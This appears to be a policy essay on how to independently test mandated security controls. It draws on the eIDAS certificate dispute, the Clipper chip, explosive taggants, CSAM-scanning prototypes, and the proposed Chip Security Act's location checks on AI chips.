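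The EU's 2014 regulation on digital identity, eIDAS, defines *qualified website authentication certificates*, which confirm the person or company behind a site. Authorities that issue them need an audit and a national regulator's approval. Browsers did not give the certificates special treatment, so in 2021 the European Commission proposed making browsers recognize them. In the version negotiators agreed in November 2023, Article 45 required recognition and Article 45a barred browser makers from measures that conflicted with Article 45.

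Google, which makes the Chrome browser, warned in *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) that Article 45 would make it harder for browsers to enforce security requirements. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, warned that any member state could issue certificates to intercept traffic anywhere in the EU. By 8 November, 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed an open letter against the plan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023).

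They feared that a government could get an approved authority to issue a false certificate for an email service, then place its own computer between a user and that service. The browser would accept the certificate, and the government could read the user's mail. Something similar had already happened on a small scale. In 2013 Google found unauthorised certificates for its own sites that traced back to a French government agency, and officials had used them to inspect traffic on a ministry's network. Browser makers could normally stop trusting such an authority at once. Under the new rules they could take only temporary precautions, and a national regulator would decide whether the certificate remained valid.

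Browser makers had a stake in the dispute because they would lose some control over whom to trust. Google also issues certificates itself, and Mozilla gets most of its income from Google. Some of their allies were not independent either. OpenSSF, an open-source security group whose members include Google and Microsoft, supported Mozilla's position in its *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU eIDAS Regulation* (2023). Internet Society's *Mandated Qualified Web Authentication Certificates (QWACs)* (2023), written with three digital rights groups, called the text ambiguous, and none of these organisations makes browsers. Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) objected more broadly to moving decisions over trust from browsers to governments, which is partly a question of who should hold power.

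The browser makers' past conduct was also useful evidence. In 2017 Google accused Symantec, then one of the largest certificate sellers, of improperly issuing at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127. Google had recently started its own certificate business, so Symantec's customers had reason to suspect its motives. But Mozilla also examined Symantec and found serious failures, and both Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018.

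The Commission considered the concerns about Article 45 unfounded. Supporters of the article told members of the European Parliament that browsers would only have to display the owner's identity, that audits kept certificate authorities honest, and that nobody had linked these certificates to surveillance since 2014. The scientists answered that the web's encryption protocol uses the same certificate to identify a site and to secure the connection. DigiNotar, which issued qualified certificates, had failed despite audits. The lack of known surveillance since 2014 was weak evidence because browsers had not yet had to accept every approved authority.

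Supporters also accused Mozilla of protecting the browsers' monopoly. Even if that was true, a member of Parliament who dismissed its objections for that reason would have missed a real problem in the text, which forbade browser makers from taking measures contrary to their new duty. Certificate sellers in the industry group European Signature Dialog, who stood to gain from the article, read it much as the critics did. According to Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a campaign site against the article, the group said that browsers would need permission from ETSI, a European standards body, to apply extra checks. When opposing sides agree on what a text requires, their shared reading deserves more weight than either side's motives.

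The regulation that took effect in May 2024 kept the duty to recognise the certificates. Browser makers may take precautions against a certificate if they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify the authorities. If a national regulator investigates and leaves the certificate's status intact, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions. According to the preamble, the duty doesn't affect browser makers' freedom to secure and encrypt web traffic as they think best. The Commission also declared that the article places no restrictions on how browsers set up encrypted connections.

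ETSI has published a method that would remove most of the danger. A website presents two certificates. The browser checks the ordinary one under its own rules before encrypting anything, and the qualified one only identifies the owner. A false qualified certificate could then mislead a user about who runs a site, but could not by itself let a government read the traffic. The scientists had warned that a preamble cannot override the articles of a law. If a regulator told a browser maker to restore a certificate it had blocked, a court might have to decide whether the Commission's reassurance was binding.

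## Getting an independent test, and deciding

Signs of good faith help an adviser decide how far to trust a warning, but only a test can show whether the warning is right. The result depends heavily on choices made before testing starts: what the testers examine, who they are, how strong an attacker they imitate, what access they get and what they publish. Whoever makes those choices can bias the result even if the testers are honest.

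### What the testers examine

When the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, it promised to let respected outsiders examine the chip's secret cipher, Skipjack. NIST invited 11 experts, who would need a security clearance, and six declined. In July 1993 the other five reported no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher by a shortcut, or could break it in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*).

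The reviewers estimated the work of trying every key from the key's length. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so a search would take about 17 million (2<sup>24</sup>) times as much work. If the cost of computing power halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1993.

The five were probably right about the cipher. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, outside cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 steps, but it did not work on the full cipher. The flaw Blaze found in 1994 was in the checksum, which the July report did not assess. Brickell and colleagues had stressed that the security of a call depended on every part of the system, and NSA staff had briefed them on the field that carried the key. But other parts were still being designed, so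 the reviewers left the wider system to a later report. Someone who heard only that experts had approved Clipper's encryption could easily have thought they had approved the whole system.

Brickell and colleagues also explained that the government wanted to keep the cipher secret because anyone who knew it could build a device that worked with Clipper phones but gave the police no access. Blaze got much the same result with a genuine card, without knowing the cipher. A test of a mandated control therefore has to cover the whole system, including the people and offices that operate it. Officials should treat approval of one part as provisional until somebody has tested the rest.

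### Who runs the test

In the late 1970s the US Senate considered a bill to require tracers, or *taggants*, in commercial explosives. The leading design was a tiny color-coded plastic chip that could survive a blast. Investigators would collect chips from the debris, read the code and get a list of the last legal buyers of that batch. Manufacturers objected that tracers would be ineffective, unsafe and too costly. A Senate committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, to investigate, and the office published *Taggants in Explosives* in 1980.

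The study's advisory panel included executives from explosives companies, an official of the National Rifle Association, police officers, an FBI agent and a representative of airline pilots. They could criticize the work, but the Office of Technology Assessment alone was responsible for the findings. The office also doubted whether the Treasury Department should decide when tracers were ready, because the department's Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had sponsored their development.

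The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) ran its own small test of whether the chips could be recovered after a bombing. ATF maintained that trained investigators could find and read them at the scene, while some manufacturers doubted that they would survive and be recoverable at all. ATF's earlier demonstrations had often recovered chips, but a sheriff's office in Ohio had usually found none. OTA had five vehicles blown up with tagged dynamite. Searchers identified no chips at the scene, but a laboratory later found more than 20 in the debris from each vehicle, enough for a reliable identification, so both sides had been partly wrong. The test covered only vehicles, however, and gave little evidence about pipe bombs or very large charges.

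Complete independence is rare because people who know a system well have usually worked on it or argued about it. David Maher, one of Skipjack's five reviewers, was working on AT&T's Clipper phone at the time. In 2021 the British government funded five prototype tools for finding child-abuse images on encrypted services, and asked REPHRAIN, a publicly funded research centre, to evaluate them. Many REPHRAIN members signed an open letter in 2023 urging Parliament to consider the scientific evidence before voting on a bill that would allow such scanning.

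The government chose a different kind of evaluator, PUBLIC, for the fund's next round. PUBLIC's *Safety Tech Challenge Fund 2 evaluation* describes the firm as a "digital transformation partner to the UK Government". PUBLIC reviewed documents and interviewed officials and the project teams. A firm that depends on government contracts has a reason to please its client, though its findings may still be correct. One remedy is to appoint two testers with opposite leanings and have them agree on the method before either sees a result.

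### How hard the testers push

Manufacturers had some evidence for their claim that tracers were dangerous. The tracer chips caused a chemical reaction when mixed with one brand of smokeless powder or with one explosive used in boosters (small charges that set off larger ones). Hercules, the company that made the powder, had tested it, but so had Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory, whose tests appeared to trace the reaction with the powder to the chips' chemically basic plastic. Tests with dynamite, gels and black powder found no problem.

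The dispute was over what the reaction meant. In the tests, chips made up 50% of the mixture, a thousand times the 0.05% that manufacturers would use in practice, and the temperature reached 120°C. ATF's contractor, the Aerospace Corporation, said failing such an extreme test did not demonstrate a hazard. Some industry representatives said the chip was unsafe until it was redesigned. The Office of Technology Assessment took a middle position, presuming the chips unsafe in the two materials that reacted until further work showed otherwise.

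The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) later explained why testers use such high concentrations. A manufacturing mistake can leave far too much additive in one place. A high concentration also speeds up reactions that might otherwise take years to appear, which matters because ammunition and boosters can sit in storage almost indefinitely. The test was therefore reasonable, but the two sides should have agreed beforehand what a failure would mean.

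For a digital control, the equivalent choice is what resources the simulated attacker has. A tester who spends a week with ordinary tools imitates a thief. If that tester fails to break in, the result is little evidence that the control would withstand a foreign intelligence agency that might spend two years. The commission should specify which attackers matter, and the report should state the time, money and access that each attack required.

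### What access the testers get

Skipjack's reviewers first met on 21 June 1993 and dated their report 28 July. They acknowledged that they could not match the NSA's evaluation in that time, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests of their own on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA staff. Their conclusion held up, but it relied heavily on the NSA, whose work they were checking.

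In August 2021, outsiders tricked Apple's photo scanner in a test that nobody had commissioned. Within hours of a developer publishing a working copy of the matching software, somebody had made a patch of gray noise with the same fingerprint as a picture of a dog. Apple relied on a separate, secret matching function on its servers as a further check, but outsiders could not test it because they had only the part of the system that ran on the phone.

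How much the false match proved depends on what fingerprints are for. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024), which opposes such scanning, explains that a fingerprint is meant to stay the same when somebody crops or recolors a picture, so different images can share one. The practical danger is that an attacker who learned a few fingerprints from the list of abuse images could flood the system with false alarms. CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* notes that researchers have published efficient attacks on all tools of this type, both to produce false matches and to hide real ones. Apple's secret second check might have stopped the false matches, but a regulator would have needed access to the servers to find out.

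REPHRAIN had a different kind of access to the five British prototypes. Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues report in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools* that the evaluators received project descriptions and progress reports every two weeks and held review sessions with the suppliers. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse media.) They then recorded whether each tool included measures that met their criteria. This let them ask questions that an attacker would ignore, such as how well a tool works for victims of different ages and ethnicities and whether users can challenge a decision. But they assessed only the available information and did not try to break the tools.

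In *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023), a member of the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its grant wrote that the team had done a very decent job with "their hands tied behind their backs". The panel member called the whole exercise intellectually dishonest because a scanner runs before encryption or after decryption, so it works the same way whether or not a service uses encryption. If that is right, the government was paying for tests of image recognition and presenting them as progress on encryption.

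### What counts as a pass, and what to publish

REPHRAIN published draft criteria in March 2022, took comments for two weeks and released the final version in July, before the evaluation began in October. Settling the criteria first kept anyone from adjusting them to suit the results. The nine criteria covered security, performance, human rights, fairness and ease of maintenance, among other things. The report appeared in February 2023, and according to the Internet Society none of the prototypes satisfied the criteria. REPHRAIN concluded that a service cannot guarantee confidentiality if software checks everything users send before it is encrypted.

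Supporters of scanning interpreted the exercise differently. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, had helped build one of the tools. It wrote in its annual report for 2022 that the work had shown a technical solution was possible. In April 2024 the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, cited the government-funded tools and said it was "perfectly possible" to pursue predators while protecting everyone else's privacy.

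The evaluation could be read in these ways because Peersman and colleagues had decided not to endorse or reject the tools, a reasonable limit for researchers assessing early prototypes. The government, however, could have announced in advance which results would lead it to drop the plan and which to continue.

Peersman and colleagues found it hard to publish useful results without helping attackers or exposing trade secrets. A sponsor can usually deal with this by publishing the scope, method, budget and conclusions immediately, and holding back the details of an attack until the flaw is fixed. The sponsor should not be able to veto the conclusions.

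Private settlements can also hide evidence. After a 1979 explosion at a booster factory in Arkansas, plaintiffs alleged that tracers were the cause. The defendants denied it, and the parties settled out of court. Almost two decades later, the National Research Council's committee could not establish whether there had been tracers at the site. A law that imposes a control can prevent this by requiring companies to report accidents to the regulator, regardless of any settlement.

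### Questions that a test cannot answer

The National Academies offered policymakers eight questions to ask about any proposal on encrypted data:

1. Would it give investigators readable data at about the scale, speed and reliability they want?
2. How would it affect the security of the data or devices involved, and cybersecurity more broadly?
3. How would it affect the privacy, civil liberties and human rights of suspects and everyone else?
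4. How would it affect commerce, competitiveness and innovation?
5. What would it cost, and who would pay?
6. Does it fit existing law and the government's other priorities?
7. How would conditions abroad affect it, and what would it do to other countries?
8. Could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively once it was running?

With small changes, the list works for most mandated controls. Security testers can help answer the questions about whether the control works and how it affects security, but the others need economists, lawyers and people the control would affect. The list doesn't weight its questions, so two readers could agree on every answer and still disagree about the proposal. The committee admitted that some important numbers are guesses, such as the share of criminals who would switch to encryption that doesn't comply with the law.

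The tracer study ran into the same difficulty over whether bombers would switch to untagged explosives. Explosives experts almost unanimously said that bombers could evade the system, while police and terrorism experts almost unanimously said that most would not bother. The Office of Technology Assessment sided with the police, partly because hijackers had not smuggled weapons past airport screening even though they could have. A panel therefore needs people who know what bombers usually do as well as people who know what they could do.

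The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) built on the eight questions. The group that wrote it included a former general counsel of the FBI and a former deputy director of the NSA, as well as Edward Felten, Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest. Landau and Rivest had co-written the 2015 report against exceptional access. The group agreed that developers can design systems that give a third party access, but its members disagreed significantly about whether the law should require it.

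Their most useful advice was to divide the problem. They concentrated on phones and left aside encrypted messages, where they found less common ground, probably because police must usually have a phone physically in hand to open it, which limits how many people one stolen key can harm. They also recommended testing a proposal in stages, first against general principles and then in technical detail. The first stage would weed out incomplete plans, such as one that doesn't explain how a company would verify a police request, before any expensive testing. They also suggested that agencies count how many encrypted devices they encounter and in what kinds of cases, because both sides lacked good data and the FBI had done this badly.

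### What a pilot is worth

Officials often have to decide before they know *q*, the yearly chance that an attacker captures the control. In the earlier invented example, a remote disable function had a benefit of $20 million a year and possible damage of $200 million, so it broke even when *q* was 10%. Suppose the evidence suggests that *q* is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The function is a good idea at 1% and a bad one at 20%.

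If officials adopt the function without testing it first, they gain $18 million a year in the good case and lose $20 million in the bad one, an average loss of $1 million. A $2 million pilot that reveals *q* lets them adopt it only in the good case, which is worth $9 million on average in the first year, or $7 million after paying for the pilot.

| Choice (invented figures, first year) | If *q* is 1% | If *q* is 20% | Average |
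|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Adopt at once | +$18 million | −$20 million | −$1 million |
| Run a pilot, then decide | +$16 million | −$2 million | +$7 million |
| Adopt, but cap an attack at 100,000 devices | +$19.8 million | +$16 million | +$17.9 million |

Real pilots are less reliable. If this one gave the right answer only 80% of the time, it would still be worth $3.2 million on average after its cost. At about 63%, it would break even. The calculation also depends on the pilot finishing before the year begins.

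To measure *q*, a pilot has to include people who try to break in, because real attackers may ignore a small trial and wait for the full system. It also has to resemble the eventual mandate. The National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use* describes a 1970s tracer trial that covered 6.4 million pounds of explosives from four manufacturers. But the trial used packaged high explosives, not the smokeless powder that reacted with the chips, and industry representatives said the manufacturers had taken unusual care with the tagged batches.

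Another country's experience can serve as a pilot. Switzerland made tracers compulsory in 1980 and at first wanted a separate code for every batch. Manufacturers could not manage this, so after two years the government let each one use a single code for all its products, changing it every six months or every 150 tons. Between 1984 and 1994, police solved 44% of bombings where they found tracers and 16% of those where they did not. But tracers may not have caused the whole difference, because bombers who use commercial explosives may be easier to catch anyway. The National Research Council's committee also doubted that Switzerland, with few explosives products and no mining, was a reliable guide for the United States.

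### Partial measures

**Limiting what one command can reach.** In the invented example, a successful attacker disables 1 million devices. If the system let nobody disable more than 100,000, the damage would fall to $20 million, and adopting the function would be worthwhile even if *q* were 20%. The cap is more useful than the pilot because it removes most of the danger, while the pilot would only measure it. But the cap must still work when an attacker has taken over the system, and it suits a control that normally acts on one device at a time.

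**Requiring a result rather than a design.** The National Academies distinguish a law that requires companies to provide access by any means they choose from one that dictates a technical approach. Leaving the method open lets companies pick a safer design and replace it when somebody finds a flaw. Phone makers, for example, chose their own designs for theft locks. But nobody can test the control until the companies have built it, and each may build it differently. A badly chosen result can also force companies into a dangerous design, as happened with early airbags when NHTSA required a crash test with unbelted dummies.

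**Letting users opt out** allows owners who distrust a safeguard to avoid its risks, and the number who do so is useful evidence of how people see it. This works when the control protects the user, as a theft lock does, but not when it is aimed at the user. The Internet Society points out that a scanner users can turn off is unlikely to help the police.

**Setting an expiry date.** A power that lapses unless lawmakers renew it puts the burden on its supporters to show that it has worked. Renewal can become a habit, though. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and renewed them for years before the broad power to demand business records lapsed in 2020. An expiry date also doesn't remove a required function from equipment that people have already bought. Weak ciphers stayed in use long after the end of the US export rules that had encouraged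 them, so the law should specify who must remove the function, and how, when the power ends.

**Writing down predictions and scoring them.** Suppose an engineer puts *q* at 20% and an official puts it at 1%, and a year passes without a capture. The engineer gave that outcome an 80% chance and the official gave it 99%, so it is only about 1.2 times as likely if the official is right. After ten such years the ratio is more than eight, but the decision will have been made long before then. Both sides should also predict things that happen more often, such as how many staff passwords will be stolen, how long it will take to cancel one, how many devices the system will wrongly disable and how many thieves will change their methods. Each prediction needs a date and someone without a stake to score it.

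### What delay costs, and who gains from it

Waiting for better evidence has its own costs. In the invented example, each year of delay loses $18 million if *q* is 1% and saves $20 million if it is 20%. A company that would have to install the function avoids its own expenses during the delay whatever *q* is, so it has a reason to ask for another study. An agency that wants the power may prefer to start before the results arrive.

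Lawmakers can weaken both sides' incentives to delay by setting a deadline before the test begins and deciding what each side would lose by missing it. If a company withholds software that the testers need, the mandate could take effect without the company's evidence. If the agency fails to publish the results, its authority could lapse.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress three options on tracers: require them but set up a procedure to decide when they were ready, put off legislation while research continued, or look for other ways to catch bombers. The office estimated that the remaining work on the plastic chips would take until 1983, which ATF thought too pessimistic. Manufacturers had argued that legislation was premature until testing was complete. Congress did not require tracers and stopped paying for ATF's research, so much of that testing remained undone.

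In 1998 the National Research Council's committee advised against requiring tracers because of their cost. The chips alone would have added 6% to 11% to the price of a premium dynamite, but 60% or more to the price of a cheap bulk explosive used in mining. The committee wanted research to continue so that a tested system would be ready if bombings with commercial high explosives increased. Eighteen years after the first study, the committee still listed the reaction with TNT products as a problem to resolve first.

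## Applying the steps to tracking AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The act itself would require makers or exporters to be able to detect such diversions. Opponents warn that the required safeguard could make the chips less secure.

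### What the Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House companion a week later, and its first sponsors included Ted Lieu, who later proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The Senate bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It would also have required the department to study further controls, including ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, and to impose those it found appropriate. The bill did not mention kill switches, but a function that slows or stops a smuggled chip would be one.

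The July redraft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) doubled the deadline to a year and added a clause about kill switches. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). Like the redraft, that version accepted inspections as an alternative to electronic checks. In June Huizenga proposed adding a fuller text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to the annual defense bill.

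| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Study before the requirement | None | Report to Congress within 210 days |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Inspections, company attestations, timed location checks or others that Commerce approves |
| Further controls after a later review | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
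| Chips inside the United States | Not mentioned | Expressly exempt |

CAIS Action Fund states that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause in the June text is weaker. It only bars reading the Act as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Commerce would not have to require a kill switch, but the clause doesn't stop it from choosing to.

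Two years after the Act passes, Commerce would have to review possible enhancements, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and could then require them. Another clause preserves its other powers under export law. A company that challenged a kill-switch requirement in court might win by pointing out that Congress had dropped the study of ways to modify smuggled chips. A legislator who wants a ban could get one more reliably by writing that Commerce "may not require" a kill switch. The same clause covers mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity, but between July 2025 and June 2026 the drafters changed "undermine" to "meaningfully undermine".

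In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Act and two other chip measures into the defense bill, and Beijing protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, agreed on 3 December to add all three. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so outsiders could not check whether the bill kept the kill-switch clause.

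### How a timed reply locates a chip

*Location verification* means checking roughly where a chip is. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a policy research group at Georgetown University, compared the available methods for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favored timed replies, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, over video inspections and inventory software. A timed check works in five steps:

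1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. Nvidia's recent chips already contain one, according to Transformer.
2. A trusted organization runs a *landmark server* at a known place near the data center where the chip should be.
3. The server sends the chip a *ping*, a short message that includes a new random number.
4. The chip signs the number with its key and replies. The signature proves which chip answered, and the new number proves that the reply is not a recording.
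5. The server measures the delay and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber. Radio links can be faster than fiber, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip would be within 1,500 km.

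Cable detours, busy routers and the chip's own signing time lengthen the delay, so they can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. A chip that is where it should be may therefore fail the check if its connection is poor. The server can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply, and using several servers can narrow down the chip's location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

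CAIS Action Fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's figure as about 20 miles at best. To confirm that a chip is within 50 miles (80 km), a server must receive the chip's reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so the server has to be nearby. Checks on chips in Malaysia can be much less precise because the country is far from China, but precision matters more in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border.

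The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Its researchers thought the necessary update to the chips' firmware (built-in software) might cost less than $1 million.

### How a smuggler could cheat

A smuggler could set up an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer pings meant for a chip in China. But without the chip's key, the computer can't sign the random number, so it has to forward each ping to the chip, and the delay shows that the chip is far away. The trick works only if the smuggler extracts the key and copies it to the computer, which can then sign immediately wherever the chip is.

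Smugglers physically possess the chip, just as the buyer of a copy-protected disc possesses the player, so they can attack it for as long as they like. The average smuggled chip was worth roughly $36,000 to $50,000 by the estimates for 2024, so spending $100,000 to extract one chip's key would lose money. But if a single flaw let smugglers cheaply extract the key from every chip of a model, the check would be useless for that model. Stealing the key the manufacturer uses to certify its chips could do even more damage, because a thief could create credentials that pass the check for chips that don't exist.

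A simpler way to cheat is to disconnect the chip from the internet, since a data center can train AI models without an outside connection. The chip then never responds to location checks, and the lack of a response does not reveal where it is. The June text would let Commerce require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but somebody would still have to investigate. Transformer notes that the office responsible, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has very limited resources. CSET therefore expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling harder, but not to stop it by themselves.

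Developers have demonstrated timed checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's own software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and uses signal delay to check whether they are at authorized sites. This is good evidence that chips can respond to pings in ordinary data centers, but weak evidence about how the checks would perform against an owner trying to fake the response.

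### Chips that need a licence to run

A location check can expose a smuggled chip but cannot stop it from working. Other proposals would make a chip slow down or stop unless it has a valid licence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes two designs from a 2024 RAND report. Under *offline licensing*, each licence allows a certain amount of processing, after which the user has to renew it. A *fixed-set* chip can communicate only with a limited number or type of other chips, which would make it harder to combine smuggled chips into a large system.

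Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review.

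Licensing is a form of remote disabling, because whoever issues the licences can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. An attack on the issuing office could also stop honest customers' chips. If licences last 30 days, renewal dates are spread evenly, and every user renews on the last day, a three-day outage would stop one chip in ten. Longer licences or early renewal would reduce that danger, but longer licences would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

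| | Location check | Licence to run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip gives no valid answer, or has no licence | Somebody investigates while the chip keeps working | The chip slows down or stops |
| Attacker steals the signing key | Smugglers can fake locations | Smugglers can issue their own licences |
| Attacker takes over the server | False or missing reports, and leaked locations | Honest users' chips can stop |
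| Main property at risk | Confidentiality | Availability |

Evidence that licensing is dangerous is therefore not evidence against location checks. Some critics of the Chip Security Act treat the two together, partly because Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, wants licensing to follow.

### Which objections apply to the Act

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely.

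Nvidia's August reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that building a kill switch into a chip would create a permanent flaw and help hackers. It never mentions location checks. Many of its examples, such as CT scanners, self-driving cars and game consoles, would fall outside the June 2026 text, which covers only products designed or marketed for data centers.

Nvidia accepts open software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional" at the start of the phrase. The omission matters because the law would require someone to verify these chips. If owners can switch the check off, smugglers will, so the check is useful only if officials treat a chip's failure to respond as a reason to inspect it.

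In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and other trade groups asked Congress for a full feasibility review. In March 2026 SIA still called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The trade groups also wanted the technology validated at a global scale first. CAIS Action Fund replied that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it.

The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software have since resolved most of this objection for Nvidia's data-center chips. The June text also allows inspections where electronic checks don't work, such as in data centers with no outside connection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy predicted that chips would need extra components and more power, but the June text does not direct Commerce to mandate hardware changes for location checks.

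In the Center's article on the 2025 bill, O'Grady warned that attackers could exploit the tracking mechanism to find or disable chips in American military and government systems. A timed check needs no disabling function, and the June text exempts chips inside the United States, though manufacturers might install the same software everywhere for convenience. CAIS Action Fund answers that the check would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities because it would use existing, authenticated channels. The check would still add software and landmark servers that attackers could probe, and testers would have to find out whether a flaw in either could give an intruder control of the chip.

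The Act also creates a danger that neither group discusses. Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user, and make companies supply the information. CAIS Action Fund says the location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, but nothing in the Act's text limits Commerce in that way. Anyone who stole the record would know the locations of other countries' AI data centers, including those of American allies. Intruders have already broken into similarly sensitive systems at the FBI and at phone companies.

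The evasion objection holds up best. O'Grady points out that a server in Singapore would have the same location whether it belonged to Google, Microsoft, or a Chinese shell company training a model on it. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad over the internet, which a location check would not detect. Another measure headed for the defense bill addresses such remote access. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that honest companies would bear the costs, while smugglers already know how to hide the real buyer.

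Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, noticed in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections. Owners who can predict an inspection can move the chips back beforehand or hide the evidence, so inspections should be random or at short notice. The June text has the same wording, but Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

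**Misuse.** Officials could use the record to watch lawful customers, or Commerce could later require a kill switch, which the Act does not rule out. Congress could address these risks by limiting what Commerce collects and turning the kill-switch clause into a ban.

**Failure.** Tech Policy Press warns of false alarms. If honest owners have a million chips abroad and 1% fail the check in a given month, officials would get 10,000 false alarms. Chips in the same data center would probably fail together, though, and one visit could clear them all. The chips would keep working in the meantime, whereas under a licensing system the same error rate could stop 10,000 of them.

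Buyers' distrust is a separate, commercial objection. CSIS argues that embedded enforcement could lead customers to prefer suppliers in countries such as France, Germany or Israel. CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because Washington could allow more exports if it could check where chips went. The Chinese regulator's complaint in 2025 came before Congress had passed any mandate, so some of the distrust does not depend on the Act. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and the department's other export powers had not solved the problem.

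### The eight checks

The questions for separating good faith from self-interest give mixed answers about Nvidia and SIA, to which Nvidia belongs.

1. **Private and public statements.** Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, Foster is a co-sponsor of the Act, and Nvidia did not comment. CAIS Action Fund separately quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". SIA's public doubts may still be sincere, since it represents other chip companies too.
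2. **What the objector already does.** Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use the software to help combat smuggling, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. This is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's account.
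3. **Uneven concern.** Nvidia already promotes tools that report each chip's temperature and power use. CAIS Action Fund argues that these reveal more than a location does. The comparison is fair for data that stay with a customer, but a government record would add another place to steal from.
4. **A checkable attack.** Nvidia's post does not describe one. Nvidia and O'Grady both rely on the Clipper chip, and O'Grady writes that its flaw allowed unauthorized access, when in fact it let users evade the police.
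5. **An acceptable design.** Nvidia names one, open software under the user's control. SIA asked for more study.
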